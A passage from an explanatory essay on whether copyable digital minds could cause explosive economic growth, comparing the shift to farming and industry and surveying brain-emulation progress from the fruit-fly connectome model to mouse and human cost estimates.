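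The $15,000 figure also leaves out the cost of robot bodies. Erdil and Besiroglu mention that an industrial spot-welding robot costs about $100,000. If every AI worker needed one, people would have to invest about 83 percent of output to reach 30 percent growth. Robots would therefore have to become much cheaper, or most AI workers would have to do jobs that need no body.

Another objection is that adding workers might raise output without making people richer, as happens when a country's population and output both double. AI workers buy nothing for themselves, so output can grow only if humans consume or invest much more per person. Erdil and Besiroglu answer that raising everyone to the living standard of the richest people in their country would multiply output many times without any new technology. The objection is weaker for emulations, which would be customers as well as workers.

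Minds made in factories could also restart the loop that broke in about 1880. More output would pay for more researchers, and their ideas would raise output further. Good ideas get harder to find, so each new researcher adds less. Even allowing for this, Erdil and Besiroglu calculate that growth would keep accelerating as long as doubling all the workers and machines raised output by at least 60 percent. They think widespread automation followed by explosive growth by 2100 is about as likely as not.

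All this supports a jump to a doubling time of one or two years more strongly than a jump to two weeks. Forethought's *The Industrial Explosion* describes three stages. In the first, AI directs human workers, which might raise physical output tenfold within a few years. In the second, robots build and run the factories. The essay estimates that, with today's physical technology and fully automated thinking, these factories could copy themselves about once a year. The time falls to days or weeks only in the third stage, when machines are built at the scale of molecules. That estimate relies on comparisons with living things and on past trends in manufacturing costs. Hanson's monthly doubling would therefore need either a new way of making things or factories that reproduce much faster than any built so far.

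### What could hold growth back

Digital minds might do most jobs but not all, and the rest could become bottlenecks. In a simple model by Erdil and Besiroglu, computers do some tasks almost for free and people move to the others. With a middling assumption about how well one task can substitute for another, output rises 100-fold if people are still needed for a tenth of tasks, but only fourfold if they are needed for half. A 100-fold rise would mean growth of 58 percent a year if it took ten years and about 10 percent a year if it took fifty. The model assumes almost unlimited computing power, but Erdil and Besiroglu estimated that all the hardware in the world at the time could run at most 100 million AI workers.

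Land and energy are harder to multiply than chips. The calculation about researchers already allows a large role for such scarce inputs, because it assumes that doubling workers and machines raises output by only 60 percent. Growth could therefore still accelerate at first despite scarcity. Scarcity would matter much more if every unit of output required a fixed amount of land or energy and nobody could find a substitute.

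Governments could also slow growth by limiting large training runs or requiring a human in courtrooms and hospitals. Erdil and Besiroglu think such rules are unlikely to prevent explosive growth, because the gains from breaking them would be so large. They give the example of England, which banned skilled workers from emigrating and restricted exports of machinery. Between the 1780s and the 1840s people smuggled out workers, machines and blueprints anyway, and England eventually repealed the bans. This is good evidence about one country trying to keep a technology to itself, but weaker evidence about a rule that most major powers wanted. Training AI also needs large data centers, which are easier to find than smuggled blueprints.

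Nordhaus (2015), in *Are We Approaching an Economic Singularity?*, reduces the dispute over bottlenecks to whether information can replace other goods and inputs. Information cannot feed people, and most goods take labor, energy and materials to produce. If buyers and producers can easily switch toward information as it gets cheaper, growth can rise very fast. If they cannot, better computers eventually stop making much difference to the economy.

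Nordhaus looked for signs of such switching in American data and defined a singularity as growth above 20 percent a year. Five of his seven tests were negative:

- Consumers were not spending a growing share of their money on the goods whose production was improving fastest.
- Productivity grew by an average of 1.3 percent a year from 1949 to 2014, and slightly more slowly after 1990.
- The price of capital goods fell more slowly relative to wages, by 0.5 percent a year after 2000 compared with 1.5 percent in the 1990s.
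- The amount of capital per unit of output was falling slightly when it should have been rising.
- Real wages grew by 1.1 percent a year after 2000, down from 2.0 percent in the 1990s.

Two of the tests were positive. Capital's share of income had been rising by almost half a percentage point a year since 2000, and software and research made up a growing share of the capital stock. At those rates, a singularity was about a century or more away. Nordhaus did not think energy needs would necessarily prevent one, because the energy used per computation had fallen about ten trillion-fold since the first electronic computers.

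Nordhaus reached the same conclusion in the version he published in 2021. Stanford Digital Economy Lab's *Tracking the economic singularity* now keeps an updated set of 12 indicators, some from Nordhaus and some new. The lab dropped his test of capital per unit of output, because automated factories might eventually produce more from each unit of capital, lowering the ratio. In July 2026 it rated two indicators as strong evidence of a transformation, four as mild and six as neutral, and saw "no decisive evidence". The neutral indicators included growth in output and productivity.

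The two strong indicators are capital's share of income and the share of software and research in business capital. Neither has recently broken from its long upward trend, but the lab's method counts a continued trend as evidence. Interest rates and electricity generation are among the mild indicators.

These tests are good evidence that an explosion had not begun by mid-2026, but they provide little evidence about whether a sudden one will come. In an example of Hanson's, a new growth mode raises the world's growth rate by 6 percent in 2041, from perhaps 3 percent a year to 3.2. In 2040 the effect is less than a tenth as large, far too small to notice. By 2047 the economy has grown by a larger factor than in the previous two million years.

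## What the moves to farming and industry did to ordinary lives

An economy can grow while most of the people in it become sicker, busier or no richer. Hanson expects copying minds to have a similar effect, creating enormous total wealth while workers earn little more than it costs to run them. He compares copying to the arrival of farming and industry, which both left evidence of how ordinary people fared. Archaeologists learn about early farmers from bones and houses, and anthropologists study people who still forage. Economic historians have wage and price records from early industrial Britain.

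### More births, then more deaths

Archaeologists can estimate birth rates from the share of skeletons in cemeteries that belong to children and teenagers. When women have more children, young people make up more of the population and therefore more of the dead. *Life History Transitions at the Origins of Agriculture* describes the most systematic study of this kind, in which the demographer Jean-Pierre Bocquet-Appel compared 200 cemeteries. He found a fairly abrupt rise in births after farming began in the Northern Hemisphere. He estimated that the average in the Levant rose from 4.5 children per woman to 10.

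Radiocarbon dates provide another measure of population growth, because more people leave more charcoal and bone for archaeologists to date. *The Neolithic Demographic Transition in Europe* (Downey, Bocaege and colleagues, 2014) compared these dates with cemetery data and found that both showed faster growth after farming arrived. Their agreement partly addresses Christiano's worry that a change in how people lived could distort the radiocarbon record, since that change would have to distort the cemetery data in the same way.

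*Demography of the Early Neolithic Population in Central Balkans* describes Bocquet-Appel's theory that farming populations at first grew by 1 to 2 percent a year, doubling every 35 to 70 years, until deaths caught up with births. Infants died of new diseases, contaminated water and food, and poor diets, and mothers breastfed them for less time. Most of the extra output from farming went into supporting more people, as in Malthus's account of wages.

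### Were early farmers less healthy?

Children who are often hungry or ill grow into shorter adults, so archaeologists use height as a rough guide to health. Some studies found that early farmers in western Europe and the eastern Mediterranean were about 10 centimeters shorter than the hunter-gatherers before them. But the farmers in Europe were mostly newcomers who may have inherited a shorter build. *The population genomics of archaeological transition in west Iberia* found that European hunter-gatherers were genetically tall and that genetic height fell sharply when farming arrived.

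Marciniak, Bergey and colleagues (2022), in *An integrative skeletal and paleogenomic analysis of stature variation*, studied 167 skeletons between about 38,000 and 2,400 years old to separate the effects of genes and childhood conditions on height. They estimated each person's height from the long bones and compared it with the height predicted from the same skeleton's DNA. Relative to these predictions, early farmers were 3.82 centimeters shorter than the hunter-gatherers. If there were no real difference, chance would produce a gap that large about 4 percent of the time.

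The result is less certain than it looks. When Marciniak and colleagues also adjusted for ancestry, the gap shrank to 2.82 centimeters, and a gap that large would appear by chance about 12 percent of the time. Only 23 of the skeletons came from before farming, and the DNA predictions explained only about 8 percent of the variation in height.

Early farmers' skulls and teeth also tend to show more signs of childhood illness or hunger. *Childhood skeletal lesions common in prehistory are present in living forager-farmers* (Anderson, Blackwell and colleagues, 2025) linked such marks to the immune systems of people alive today, which makes it more believable that the marks are signs of ill health. *Early Life Conditions and Physiological Stress following the Transition to Farming in Central/Southeast Europe* (Macintosh, Pinhasi and Stock, 2016) examined 407 skeletons and found that growth suffered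 after farming arrived and took about 6,000 years to recover.

Farming did not harm people everywhere. In *Altiplano agricultural origins was a process of economic resilience, not hardship*, Flores-Blanco, Hall and colleagues (2025) analyzed the bones of 16 people who lived near Lake Titicaca during the move to farming. Plants supplied about 84 percent of their protein, the same as for foragers in the region thousands of years earlier. The sample is small and a steady diet does not rule out new diseases, but the finding counts against the idea that hunger always drove people to farm. In the central Mediterranean, the changes associated with farming were part of trends that ran for millennia before and after it, according to *Multiproxy bioarchaeological data reveals interplay between growth, diet and population dynamics*.

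The foragers' lives were hard too. *The evolution of health inequalities in the western world* puts their life expectancy at 20 to 40 years.

### Longer hours and less food per hour

Foragers and farmers usually live in different environments, so comparing their working hours can mislead. Dyble, Thorley and colleagues reduced this problem by studying a single people, the Agta of the northern Philippines, some of whom now farm (*Engagement in agricultural work is associated with reduced leisure time among Agta hunter-gatherers*, 2019). The researchers recorded at regular intervals what 359 people in ten communities were doing between 6 a.m. and 6 p.m.

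According to the University of Cambridge, Agta who mainly farmed worked about 30 hours a week outside the camp, compared with about 20 hours for foragers. Women accounted for most of the difference. In the communities that farmed most, they had half as much leisure as in those that only foraged. Women may have faced extra hardship in prehistory too. Scimex's *Environmental stress rather than genetics influenced height differences in early Neolithic people* reports that genes and diet cannot fully explain the height gap between men and women among early farmers in northern Europe, so customs may have contributed.

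However, Agta foragers benefit from trading with nearby farmers. *Relatedness within and between Agta residential groups* estimates that they trade away 28 percent of their foraged food by weight, usually for rice, and get roughly three times as many calories in return. If the traded food is typical of what they gather, trade gives them about 56 percent more calories overall. Without it, they would have to work about 31 hours to get what they now get from 20, which would close the gap in working hours with the farmers. Foragers before farming had no farmers to trade with, although they often lived in richer places than foragers do now.

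Bowles (2011), in *Cultivation of cereals by the first farmers was not more productive than foraging*, used data on foragers and on farmers with hand tools to compare how much food each group gets from an hour of work. He included the time spent processing food and replacing seed and spoiled grain. Farming yielded 1,041 calories an hour and foraging 1,662. At those rates, farmers would need about 9.6 hours of work a day to provide a family of five with 10,000 calories, and foragers would need about 6.

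The foragers' results varied widely, so the exact gap is uncertain. But most of the likely errors make early farming look better than it was. Recent farmers have metal tools and crops improved over thousands of years, while recent foragers have lost many of the best coasts and river valleys. Farming also carries more risk, because one bad season can ruin a village's harvest. When Bowles adjusted for risk and for the long wait between planting and eating, farming's return fell from 63 percent of foraging's to 58 percent.

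### Centuries of equal houses

Archaeologists often measure inequality by comparing house sizes within a settlement. They use the Gini coefficient, which is 0 if all the houses are the same size and approaches 1 if one house takes up almost all the space. A village in which half the houses are three times as large as the other half has a Gini of 0.25.

Kerig, Crema and colleagues (2025), in *100 generations of wealth equality after the Neolithic transitions*, compared settlements in nine regions from the 2,000 years before and after crops became common. The typical Gini in most regions was between 0.2 and 0.3. They found no marked rise in inequality after farming began, only a weak sign of one after crops spread. If anything, inequality fell after people began herding animals and using them to pull plows. *Five thousand years of inequality in the Carpathian Basin* also found a low average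 Gini, 0.209, and no significant change between early and late prehistory.

House sizes can miss some kinds of inequality. Kerig and colleagues describe leaders in New Guinea who gained power by collecting pigs and shells and then giving them away. Their houses were not much larger than anyone else's.

Lasting inequality typically began more than a thousand years after people started growing crops, according to *Economic inequality is fueled by population scale, land-limited production, and settlement hierarchies*, which covers more than 47,000 homes at over 1,100 sites. Washington State University's *New study reveals wealth inequality’s deep roots in human prehistory* (2025) puts the delay at roughly 1,500 years. By then populations had grown, land had become scarce, and some settlements had gained power over others.

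These studies suggest that a new way of making a living need not create inequality until something essential runs short. If minds could be copied, that shortage could come quickly. By Hanson's estimate, farming economies doubled about every 909 years, or less than twice in 1,500 years. An economy that doubled every month would grow as much in about seven weeks. It would also start with today's unequal ownership of land and shares, whereas the first farmers started with houses of similar size.

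### Why farming spread anyway

Bowles explains why a forager might plant a few seeds even though farming yielded less food per hour on average. Suppose her best hours of foraging bring in 2,500 calories each, but the last hour of the day brings in only 600. If an hour of planting eventually yields 1,000, she gets more food by planting during that last hour. This does not explain why people gave up foraging almost completely, because that meant also giving up the hours that yielded 2,500.

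He explains the full change by arguing that farming helped groups grow and fight, even if it left each member worse off. Mothers who stayed in one place could raise more children because they did not have to carry them between camps. Farmers also had grain and animals that others might steal, so they had reason to invest in weapons. With more people living close together, farmers could then push their neighbors off the land.

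Farming can become the main way of life through a small difference in population growth, even if no forager decides that farming is better. Suppose 100 farmers live beside 100 foragers, whose numbers stay the same. If the number of farmers grows by 1 percent a year, there are nearly 2,000 of them after 300 years, and the foragers make up less than 5 percent of the population.

Something close to this seems to have happened in Europe, where farming advanced about one kilometer a year. LaPolice, Williams and Huber (2025), in *Modeling the European Neolithic expansion suggests predominant within-group mating and limited cultural transmission*, simulated the process and compared the results with DNA from 618 early European farmers. The simulation matched the DNA best when farmers and foragers hardly ever had children together and fewer than one farmer in a thousand converted a forager each year.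 Farming therefore spread mainly because farmers moved in and multiplied. The exact rates depend on the model's assumptions, such as that farmers lived twenty times as densely as foragers.

Copying could spread in the same way. A mind that agrees to be copied for low pay can fill a trade with its copies, even if each copy has a harder life than the original did. Stored minds and the hardware they run on would attract thieves, as stored grain did, so their owners would have reason to invest in defense. Copies of the same mind could also act together on a larger scale than separate individuals could.

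This parallel shows that copying could spread without benefiting the people involved, but it does not show that this is inevitable. A village could not easily stop its neighbors from having children, but a government could try to limit copying by inspecting data centers or restricting chip sales. Copying could also spread much faster than farming did, because digital workers do not need nearby land to compete. For example, an emulated lawyer running in Norway could take clients from lawyers in Brazil on her first day.

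### How long British wages lagged behind output

Industry also raised output before it did much for most workers. In *Engels’ pause*, a study of Britain between 1760 and 1913, the economic historian Robert Allen reports that output per worker grew in the first half of the nineteenth century while wages, adjusted for prices, stagnated. The rate of profit doubled, and profits took a growing share of national income from both workers and landowners. After mid-century, wages grew in line with output per worker. The title refers to Friedrich Engels, who wrote about the poverty of English workers in the 1840s.

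A worker who took her first job at 15 in 1800 and died at 50 would have spent her entire working life in the first stage. The later rise in wages would have helped only her children or grandchildren.

The gap between wages and output per worker looks smaller in later estimates. ITIF (2020), a think tank that argues for new technology, cites figures from the economic historian Nicholas Crafts showing that wages rose 12 percent between 1770 and 1820, while output per worker rose 16 percent. Crafts attributes the slow wage growth mainly to slow productivity growth, which stayed below 0.4 percent a year until 1830. He also found that labor's share of national income changed little, which conflicts with Allen's claim that profits grew at workers' expense.

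Bouscasse, Nakamura and Steinsson (2025), in *When Did Growth Begin?*, attribute the stagnant wages to rapid population growth. They estimate that productivity rose 2 percent per decade between 1600 and 1800 and 5 percent per decade between 1810 and 1860, but the growing number of workers held wages down until the faster growth had gone on for some time.

How copying would affect wages depends on which explanation is right. If slow productivity growth was the main reason wages stayed low, an economy that grew much faster might raise them much sooner. If population growth was the reason, the recovery that British workers eventually saw might never come, because copies could multiply far faster than families ever did.

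As people in Britain moved from farming into industry, land became less important to production, so landowners' share of income fell. Barnett and others expect the opposite once digital workers are plentiful, because land and energy would become the scarce inputs. Landowners could then be among those who gain most.

### Do values follow the way people make a living?

The historian Ian Morris argues in *Foragers, Farmers, and Fossil Fuels* that changes in how people get energy have changed what they believe. He points out that most people today approve of democracy and equality between men and women, while most people in the 10,000 years before the nineteenth century did not. Ranalli (2016), in *Fueling Value Change*, summarizes the pattern Morris sees. As societies capture more energy per person, they tolerate less violence. They became more tolerant of hierarchy when they took up farming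 and less tolerant when they turned to fossil fuels.

In his Overcoming Bias review *Ian Morris on Foragers, Farmers, Industry, & Ems*, Hanson accepts this for foragers and farmers. Both were so poor that a small advantage could let one group replace another, and both ways of life lasted long enough for many groups to fail. But industry has lasted fewer than a dozen generations, and most people in rich countries no longer die for lack of resources. Surveys also show that individuals change their values as they get richer. Hanson therefore thinks that wealth has mostly freed people from the pressures of farming life, such as fear and religious conformity, and let them drift back toward foragers' habits.

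He predicts from this that poor emulations would become more like farmers. Overcoming Bias' *Forage vs Farm Future* suggests that self-control, self-sacrifice and religion could help them accept their way of life, and that religious emulations might be more willing to let a better version replace them. Low incomes would make it easier to enforce rules through fear.

Morris suggests that a new era could begin by 2082, perhaps with emulations of the entire human population. Hanson forecasts a harsher future, in which most copies come from about a thousand people.

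The Humanist's *Foragers, Farmers, and Fossil Fuels* calls Morris's book brilliant but limited, and warns that his phrase "each age gets the thought it needs" is close to a tautology. If whatever people believed counts as what their age needed, no evidence could prove him wrong. Pitetti (2017), in *Ian Morris. Foragers, Farmers, and Fossil Fuels*, reports a political objection from the classicist Richard Seaford, who accused Morris of treating the ideology of modern capitalism as a law of nature and simply assuming that competition and efficiency drive all cultural change. Morris dismissed the charge, but it also applies to Hanson's forecast, which depends on competition staying strong and governments not limiting it.

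Caplan doubts that people have changed so much. In his June 2016 critique for Econlib, he wrote that he finds Shakespeare's characters more believable than those in modern fiction, and that Roman historians make more sense to him than modern ones. He also rejects Hanson's link between wealth and liberal values, arguing that rich people are more liberal socially but more conservative economically. The first argument is weak evidence, because readers can understand a character who accepts slavery without accepting it themselves. The second is a real problem for a theory that puts poor farmers at one end of a single scale and rich liberals at the other.

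The house-size studies also pose a problem for Morris. If farming by itself led people to accept inequality, large differences between houses should have appeared sooner than 1,500 years after the first crops. Scarce land and powerful towns seem to explain the change better than farming alone. Morris could reply that values and institutions took a long time to adapt, but then we could learn little from his theory about the first decades of a new era.

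Hanson's forecast is also hard to reconcile with his claim that poor emulations need not suffer hunger or illness. If wealth changes people's values by making them feel safe, emulations that never go hungry might keep the values of rich people despite their low pay. Selection could still favor stoic minds, but it would have to overcome this effect. Designed AI has no farmer or forager past to return to. Its behavior depends on what developers train it to do and which systems customers prefer.

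### Farming, industry and copying compared

Copying minds resembles the move to farming in some ways and the move to industry in others. The table compares past changes in Europe with what Hanson and others expect from copying.

| | Farming | Industry | Copying |
|---|---|---|---|
| Speed compared with a lifetime | Advanced about 40 km in 40 years | Wages lagged for up to a working life | Most jobs could change within a few years |
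| What happened to the existing population | Incoming farmers mostly outnumbered or displaced it | It supplied the new workers | Digital minds would outnumber humans, who might live on what they own |
| Whether people could refuse | Often, while they kept enough land | They could avoid the factory but not its effect on prices | They could refuse to be copied but not avoid lower wages |
| Whether the newcomers were the same kind of being | Yes | Yes, often the same families | Partly for emulations, no for designed AI |

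The difference in speed may matter most to the people living through each change. Farming spread at one kilometer a year and took about 3,000 years to cross 3,000 kilometers of Europe, so most foragers would have seen little change in their lifetimes. In industrial Britain, a weaver's children could learn a different trade. In Hanson's example of falling computer prices, machines go from doing a quarter of all job types to three-quarters in four years, so a 45-year-old accountant would have to adjust mid-career rather than leave it to the next generation.

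Early industry drew many of its workers from farming families, although industrial societies later displaced almost all of the world's remaining foragers, as Hanson notes in *The Age of Em*. Copying minds could give even fewer people a part in the new economy than farming did. Modern Europeans still get 10 to 15 percent of their ancestry from the hunter-gatherers whom farmers displaced, but if employers copied only a thousand people, almost everyone alive would have no copies.

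Some people refused farming. *Spread of the cycles* notes that some groups went back to foraging, and a few Agta communities still do no farming. But refusal worked only while foragers had good land, and Bowles points out that stronger farming societies took much of it. Someone who refused to be copied would face a similar problem, because a few willing rivals could take over her trade. She could keep refusing much longer if she owned shares or received public support. A copy would be in an even weaker position, because it would exist only after its original had agreed.

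Farmers and industrial workers were human, so the benefits of each change could eventually reach the descendants of the people it had harmed. Europeans regained their height over thousands of years, and British workers' grandchildren earned higher wages. An emulation would remember a human childhood and might care about human friends, but its success would not automatically benefit anyone else's family. A designed AI without experiences could not benefit at all, so everything it produced would go to its owners and customers, or to people a government chose to support.

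## Whether emulated brains or designed AI come first

Hanson's forecasts about marriage, friendship and rank among copies depend on emulations doing most of the world's work. If designed AI fills those jobs first, human psychology won't be a guide to how the workers behave. Hanson expected emulations within perhaps a century. He assumed that AI built by other means would be less than halfway to human abilities when emulations arrived, so employers would want emulated labor for a substantial period.

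### How far Hanson expected AI to have come

The assumption rests on an informal poll. Hanson told io9 that he had asked experienced AI researchers how far their own subfields had moved toward human ability in twenty years. They typically answered 5 to 10 percent of the way, with no noticeable acceleration. At that rate, reaching human ability would take two to four centuries in total.

In *Researcher returns diminish*, on Overcoming Bias, Hanson worked out what would follow if emulations arrived halfway to designed AI. At today's pace the world economy would double about 20 times in three centuries, so ten doublings would remain. If AI research kept pace with an economy that doubled every month, designed AI would catch up in ten months. Emulations running at a thousand times human speed would experience those ten months as more than 800 years.

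The poll is outdated. It covered subfields one at a time, but a single method, training large neural networks, later advanced many of them together. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* found leading systems matching experts on tests in many professional subjects. The AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) shifted its median dates about a year and a half earlier for AI that equals top experts at virtually all cognitive tasks.

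Designed AI's clearest remaining gap is in long, messy jobs. *What the hell happened with AGI timelines in 2026* (2026), a podcast episode from 80,000 Hours, describes a real café and a real shop where AI managers deal with staff, suppliers and government paperwork. The episode lists the nature of this gap among the four biggest unresolved questions in forecasting. Designed AI is well past halfway in work that someone can set and grade on a computer, but its progress is harder to judge in work that depends on other people or on physical objects.

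In *When will computers be smarter than humans*, written when GPT-3 and DALL-E were in the news, Hanson still guessed that emulation was a bit more likely than language models to reach human level first. He gave 2150 as his median date for human-level AI and was "pretty sure" it would not come within thirty years. He recalled leaving physics for AI in 1983 because of impressive demonstrations, and noted that similar ones had appeared every decade since 1950.

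He prefers to measure progress by pay, and AI earns a tiny share of what human workers earn. But in his own growth model, after a long delay, computers can take over most jobs within a few years, so a small share today is weak evidence about how much time is left.

In the more recent post *AI is Acceleration*, Hanson writes that recent events "haven't actually taught us that much more" about AI's social effects. He expects wages to fall to subsistence once AIs can replace nearly all human labor, and this prediction does not depend on whether emulations or designed AI come first. He mentions emulations only in passing.

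### From a wiring map to a running model

The *State of Brain Emulation Report 2025* distinguishes emulations from simulations, which reproduce what a brain does but not how it does it. A language model trained on someone's diary is a simulation. If a friend asked it about a childhood memory the diary left out, it would probably invent an answer, while an emulation would either have the memory or say that it didn't.

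The report's minimum requirements for an emulation include a complete and accurate wiring map, varied cell types, chemical signals that adjust how cells respond, and connections that grow and disappear with experience. No existing model meets them all, even for a worm.

Work on the fruit fly shows how far a wiring map can go by itself. Researchers photographed thin slices of a female fly's brain with electron microscopes, then traced 139,255 neurons and about 50 million synapses, the connections between them. Shiu, Sterne and colleagues (2024), in *A Drosophila computational brain model reveals sensorimotor processing*, turned the map into a program covering 127,400 neurons. Two equations describe each neuron:

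dv/dt = (g − (v + 52)) ÷ 20

dg/dt = −g ÷ 5

Here v is the neuron's voltage in millivolts, g is the push it gets from other neurons, and t is time in milliseconds. At rest, v is −52. When an upstream neuron fires, then 1.8 milliseconds later g rises by 0.275 for each synapse between the two cells if the upstream neuron excites others, or falls by that amount if it inhibits them. The push then fades and the voltage drifts back toward rest. If v reaches −45, the neuron fires, returns to −52 and cannot fire again for 2.2 milliseconds. By these equations, a single signal makes a resting neuron fire only if it arrives through about 160 synapses, so weaker signals have to arrive close together to make it fire.

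The map gives the number of synapses between each pair of neurons, and software predicts whether each neuron excites or inhibits others. The voltages and delays come from earlier experiments and models and are the same for every neuron. Shiu and colleagues set only one number themselves, the 0.275.

When researchers switched on the sugar-sensing neurons in a model of a fly's brain, the signal reached a motor neuron that helps extend the mouthpart, as it does in a real fly. After they randomly shuffled the connection strengths, this happened in only 1 of 100 runs, so the result depends on the actual wiring.

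They also switched on 106 types of neuron one at a time, both in the model and, using light, in living flies. The model predicted that 11 types would make the fly extend its mouthpart. Ten of them did, as did four others. The model was right about 101 of the 106 types, which may be where Futurism got its figure of 95 percent accuracy. A guess that no type would have this effect would have been right for 92 of them, or 87 percent. Of the 164 predictions that Shiu and colleagues could test, 91 percent were correct, or 84 percent excluding this experiment.

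Some of the successes were new discoveries. For example, the model predicted that a group of taste neurons previously thought to trigger attraction would discourage feeding, and experiments on living flies confirmed this.

Some of the model's mistakes probably occur because its neurons are all silent until something excites them, so activating a neuron that only inhibits others changes nothing. In a living fly, activating the same neuron might suppress another inhibitory neuron and so trigger a movement. The model also leaves out hunger, the shapes of neurons, and chemical signals that travel outside synapses.

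The fly model cannot learn, because nothing in its equations changes the strength of a synapse. A real fly can learn to avoid a smell, but the model would always respond to that smell in the same way. The map of connections doesn't include the rules for how synapses change, since it records each connection at a single moment after the fly's death. *Will whole brain emulation matter for the AI transition*, a 2026 memo on the forum LessWrong, explains why those rules are hard to find. Researchers would need to watch the same synapses change over hours or days in a living brain, but the methods that can resolve synapses destroy the tissue.

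### Giving the fly a body

In March 2026 the company Eon Systems linked this brain model to a simulated fly body with 87 joints. The company's *How the Eon Team Produced a Virtual Embodied Fly* (2026) describes a loop that repeats every 15 milliseconds. Virtual sugar or dust activates the matching sensory neurons, and the brain model calculates how the activity spreads. The program then reads a few neurons that carry commands from the brain to the body, and uses their activity to steer the fly, set its walking speed, or start grooming or feeding. The fly's movement changes what it senses in the next cycle.

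The virtual fly walks toward food, stops to clean its antennae, and eats, but its steps come from separate controllers trained to imitate real flies. Eon Systems compares the brain's role to working a car's steering wheel and pedals. The team used only a handful of a fly's more than 1,000 command neurons and manually set how strongly each one affects the body. The model processes what the fly sees, but this hardly affects what the fly does.

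A lifelike walk is therefore no evidence that the brain model is accurate. The choice of when to groom or eat is better evidence, but the model had already shown those responses without a body. Eon Systems warns that the result does not prove that wiring alone is enough to recover all of a fly's behavior. According to The Decoder's *Startup claims first full brain emulation of a fruit fly*, the company had published code for the brain model but not for the new link to the body.

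A newer map could replace some of the guesswork. *A connectomics milestone* (Januszewski and Jain, 2026) describes the complete wiring of a male fly's brain and nerve cord, which Google, the Janelia research campus and other partners released on September 3. The map contains more than 166,000 neurons and 125 million connections. Eon's model lacks a nerve cord, the fly's equivalent of a spinal cord, so a future version that includes one could follow commands further toward the muscles. The project took a decade, including years of checking by people.

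### From a fly to a mouse and a human

A mouse brain has about 70 million neurons, 500 times as many as a fly's. *Building Brains on a Computer* (Schons, 2026) compares two estimates of the time and money needed to map one. In 2023 the Wellcome Trust, a British charity that funds research, estimated that imaging would cost $200 million to $300 million, that human correction of the tracing would cost another $7 billion to $21 billion, and that the work would take up to 17 years. Schons, who led the 2025 report on brain emulation, now thinks about five years and $100 million could be enough, although later in the essay he puts the cost of a first mouse map in the low hundreds of millions. Both estimates cover only the wiring map, not recordings from living neurons or the work of building and testing a model.

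Nearly all of the saving comes from correcting the tracing. Google's PATHFINDER software reduces that work about 80-fold. If it did the same for a whole mouse brain, Wellcome's estimate for correction would fall to about $90 million to $260 million. With Wellcome's imaging costs, the total would be about $290 million to $560 million. Reaching $100 million would therefore require cheaper imaging too. One method swells brain tissue to about twenty times its normal size, so ordinary light microscopes can show the connections.

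The table gives Schons's estimates, which he calls optimistic.

| | Fruit fly | Mouse | Human |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neurons | About 140,000 | 70 million | 86 billion |
| Cost of a first wiring map | Already exists | Low hundreds of millions of dollars | About $100 billion |
| Cost of a first convincing model | About $100 million | About $1 billion | Tens of billions |
| Expected date of that model | In 3 to 8 years | 2030s | Late 2040s |
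| Possible further delay | Not given | 10 years | 20 to 50 years |

He adds that the mouse and human models could easily cost ten times as much. The human figures are also hard to reconcile, because the map costs more than the finished model. The map estimate uses current equipment costs, so the forecast seems to hold only if those costs fall several-fold by the 2040s.

Besides money, modelers need recordings of neurons firing to set each neuron's properties. The best recordings cover about half of a worm's 300 neurons and about a million neurons in a mouse, just over 1 percent of the total. Schons expects complete recordings of mammal brains to remain infeasible in the near term. Researchers would instead have to infer each neuron's behavior from its structure and chemistry, an approach he calls speculative.

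More computing power would not make up for the lack of a detailed map of the human brain's wiring. In 2024, researchers at Fudan University ran a model with 86 billion neurons on 14,000 chips, and it took about ten hours to simulate five minutes of brain activity. They had to guess the wiring from an MRI scan far too coarse to show single cells.

Eon Systems hopes to emulate a mouse brain within two years, according to The Decoder. That looks very unlikely, since a US National Institutes of Health project aims to scan only a thirtieth of a mouse brain by 2028. The *State of Brain Emulation Report 2025* estimates that fewer than 500 people worldwide work directly on brain emulation.

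Most other forecasts for emulating a human brain are later than Schons's. The Allen Institute's *How far are we from a human brain simulation* says a simulation is probably a few decades away. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026) cites Sandberg and Bostrom's 2008 roadmap for an estimate of about a 50 percent chance by 2064. The neuroscientists whom Zeleznikow-Johnston and colleagues surveyed gave a median date of around 2125.

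Schons also expects the first human model to combine data from many brains, so it would lack the individual memories and personality that Hanson's scenario requires. It would not know contract law, for example, and an employer could not choose it for being the best lawyer alive. Hanson's emulated workers would therefore come later than this first model.

### If AI speeds up brain research

Designed AI could make emulation arrive much sooner by doing the research. The LessWrong memo estimates that even with superintelligent help, a first human emulation would take at least six months and more realistically over a year. AI could trace neurons almost for free, but someone would still have to preserve, swell, stain and photograph the tissue. The chemical steps alone take several weeks. Scanning one human brain in a year would require about 16,000 microscopes and 1,000 to 2,000 laboratory workers,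 or robots to replace them.

Researchers would also have to practice on whole mouse brains. Scanning destroys the brain, so they could not go back to measure a molecule they later found to be important. To learn how synapses change, they might have to grow neurons in the laboratory, which takes months. An emulation with slightly wrong rules might still talk sensibly, but its learning, moods and personality could drift, much as a person's can after years on a drug.

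A year might be a long delay, because if an economy run by designed AI doubled every month, it would be about 4,000 times as large by the time the first emulation started work. Even if the economy grew far more slowly, AI would already be doing most of the jobs in which Hanson expected emulations to form teams and social classes.

The first emulations would also be very expensive workers. The memo estimates that running one at human speed would take between 10,000 and 40,000 chips comparable to Nvidia's H100. At the October 2026 rent of $2.74 an hour per chip, 20,000 chips cost about $55,000 an hour. If that price halved every two and a half years, it would take about 25 years to fall to $50 an hour. These figures are rough, and Claude, an AI model, wrote most of the appendix that contains the detailed accounting. Schons also gives a figure of 20,000 chips for a human brain, but for a model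 with much simpler neurons.

### If governments favor emulations

A government could try to make emulated brains come first by restricting designed AI and paying for brain research. People who favor this usually hope that emulations would be safer, because they would start with human values and could help supervise AI. Schons first took up the subject partly for this reason, but AI has advanced so quickly that he is now less sure it would work. If his optimistic dates are right, the restrictions would have to last more than twenty years. Supervision would also be limited at first, since by the memo's estimate, 1 percent of the world's AI chips at the end of 2026 could run only about 20 emulations.

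*A case that whole brain emulation research is net harmful*, on the Effective Altruism Forum, raises a different objection. Researchers would have to build partial emulations before a whole one, and AI developers could use those to make their own systems more capable. By the memo's calculation, spending $100 million on emulation would bring advanced AI forward by only about a day, so the danger looks small at present budgets. But a program large enough to produce emulations before advanced AI would need far more money. If the effect grew in proportion to spending, $100 billion would bring advanced AI forward by almost three years, unless the restrictions on AI held.

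Even if designed AI did all the work, some people might still pay to be emulated so that they could outlive their bodies. The emulated population would then come from those who could afford it, not from the thousand most productive workers. Emulations could still fall in love and compete for status, but there would be little reason to expect them to be the workaholics Hanson describes.

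## What copied AI workers and shared robot control programs show so far

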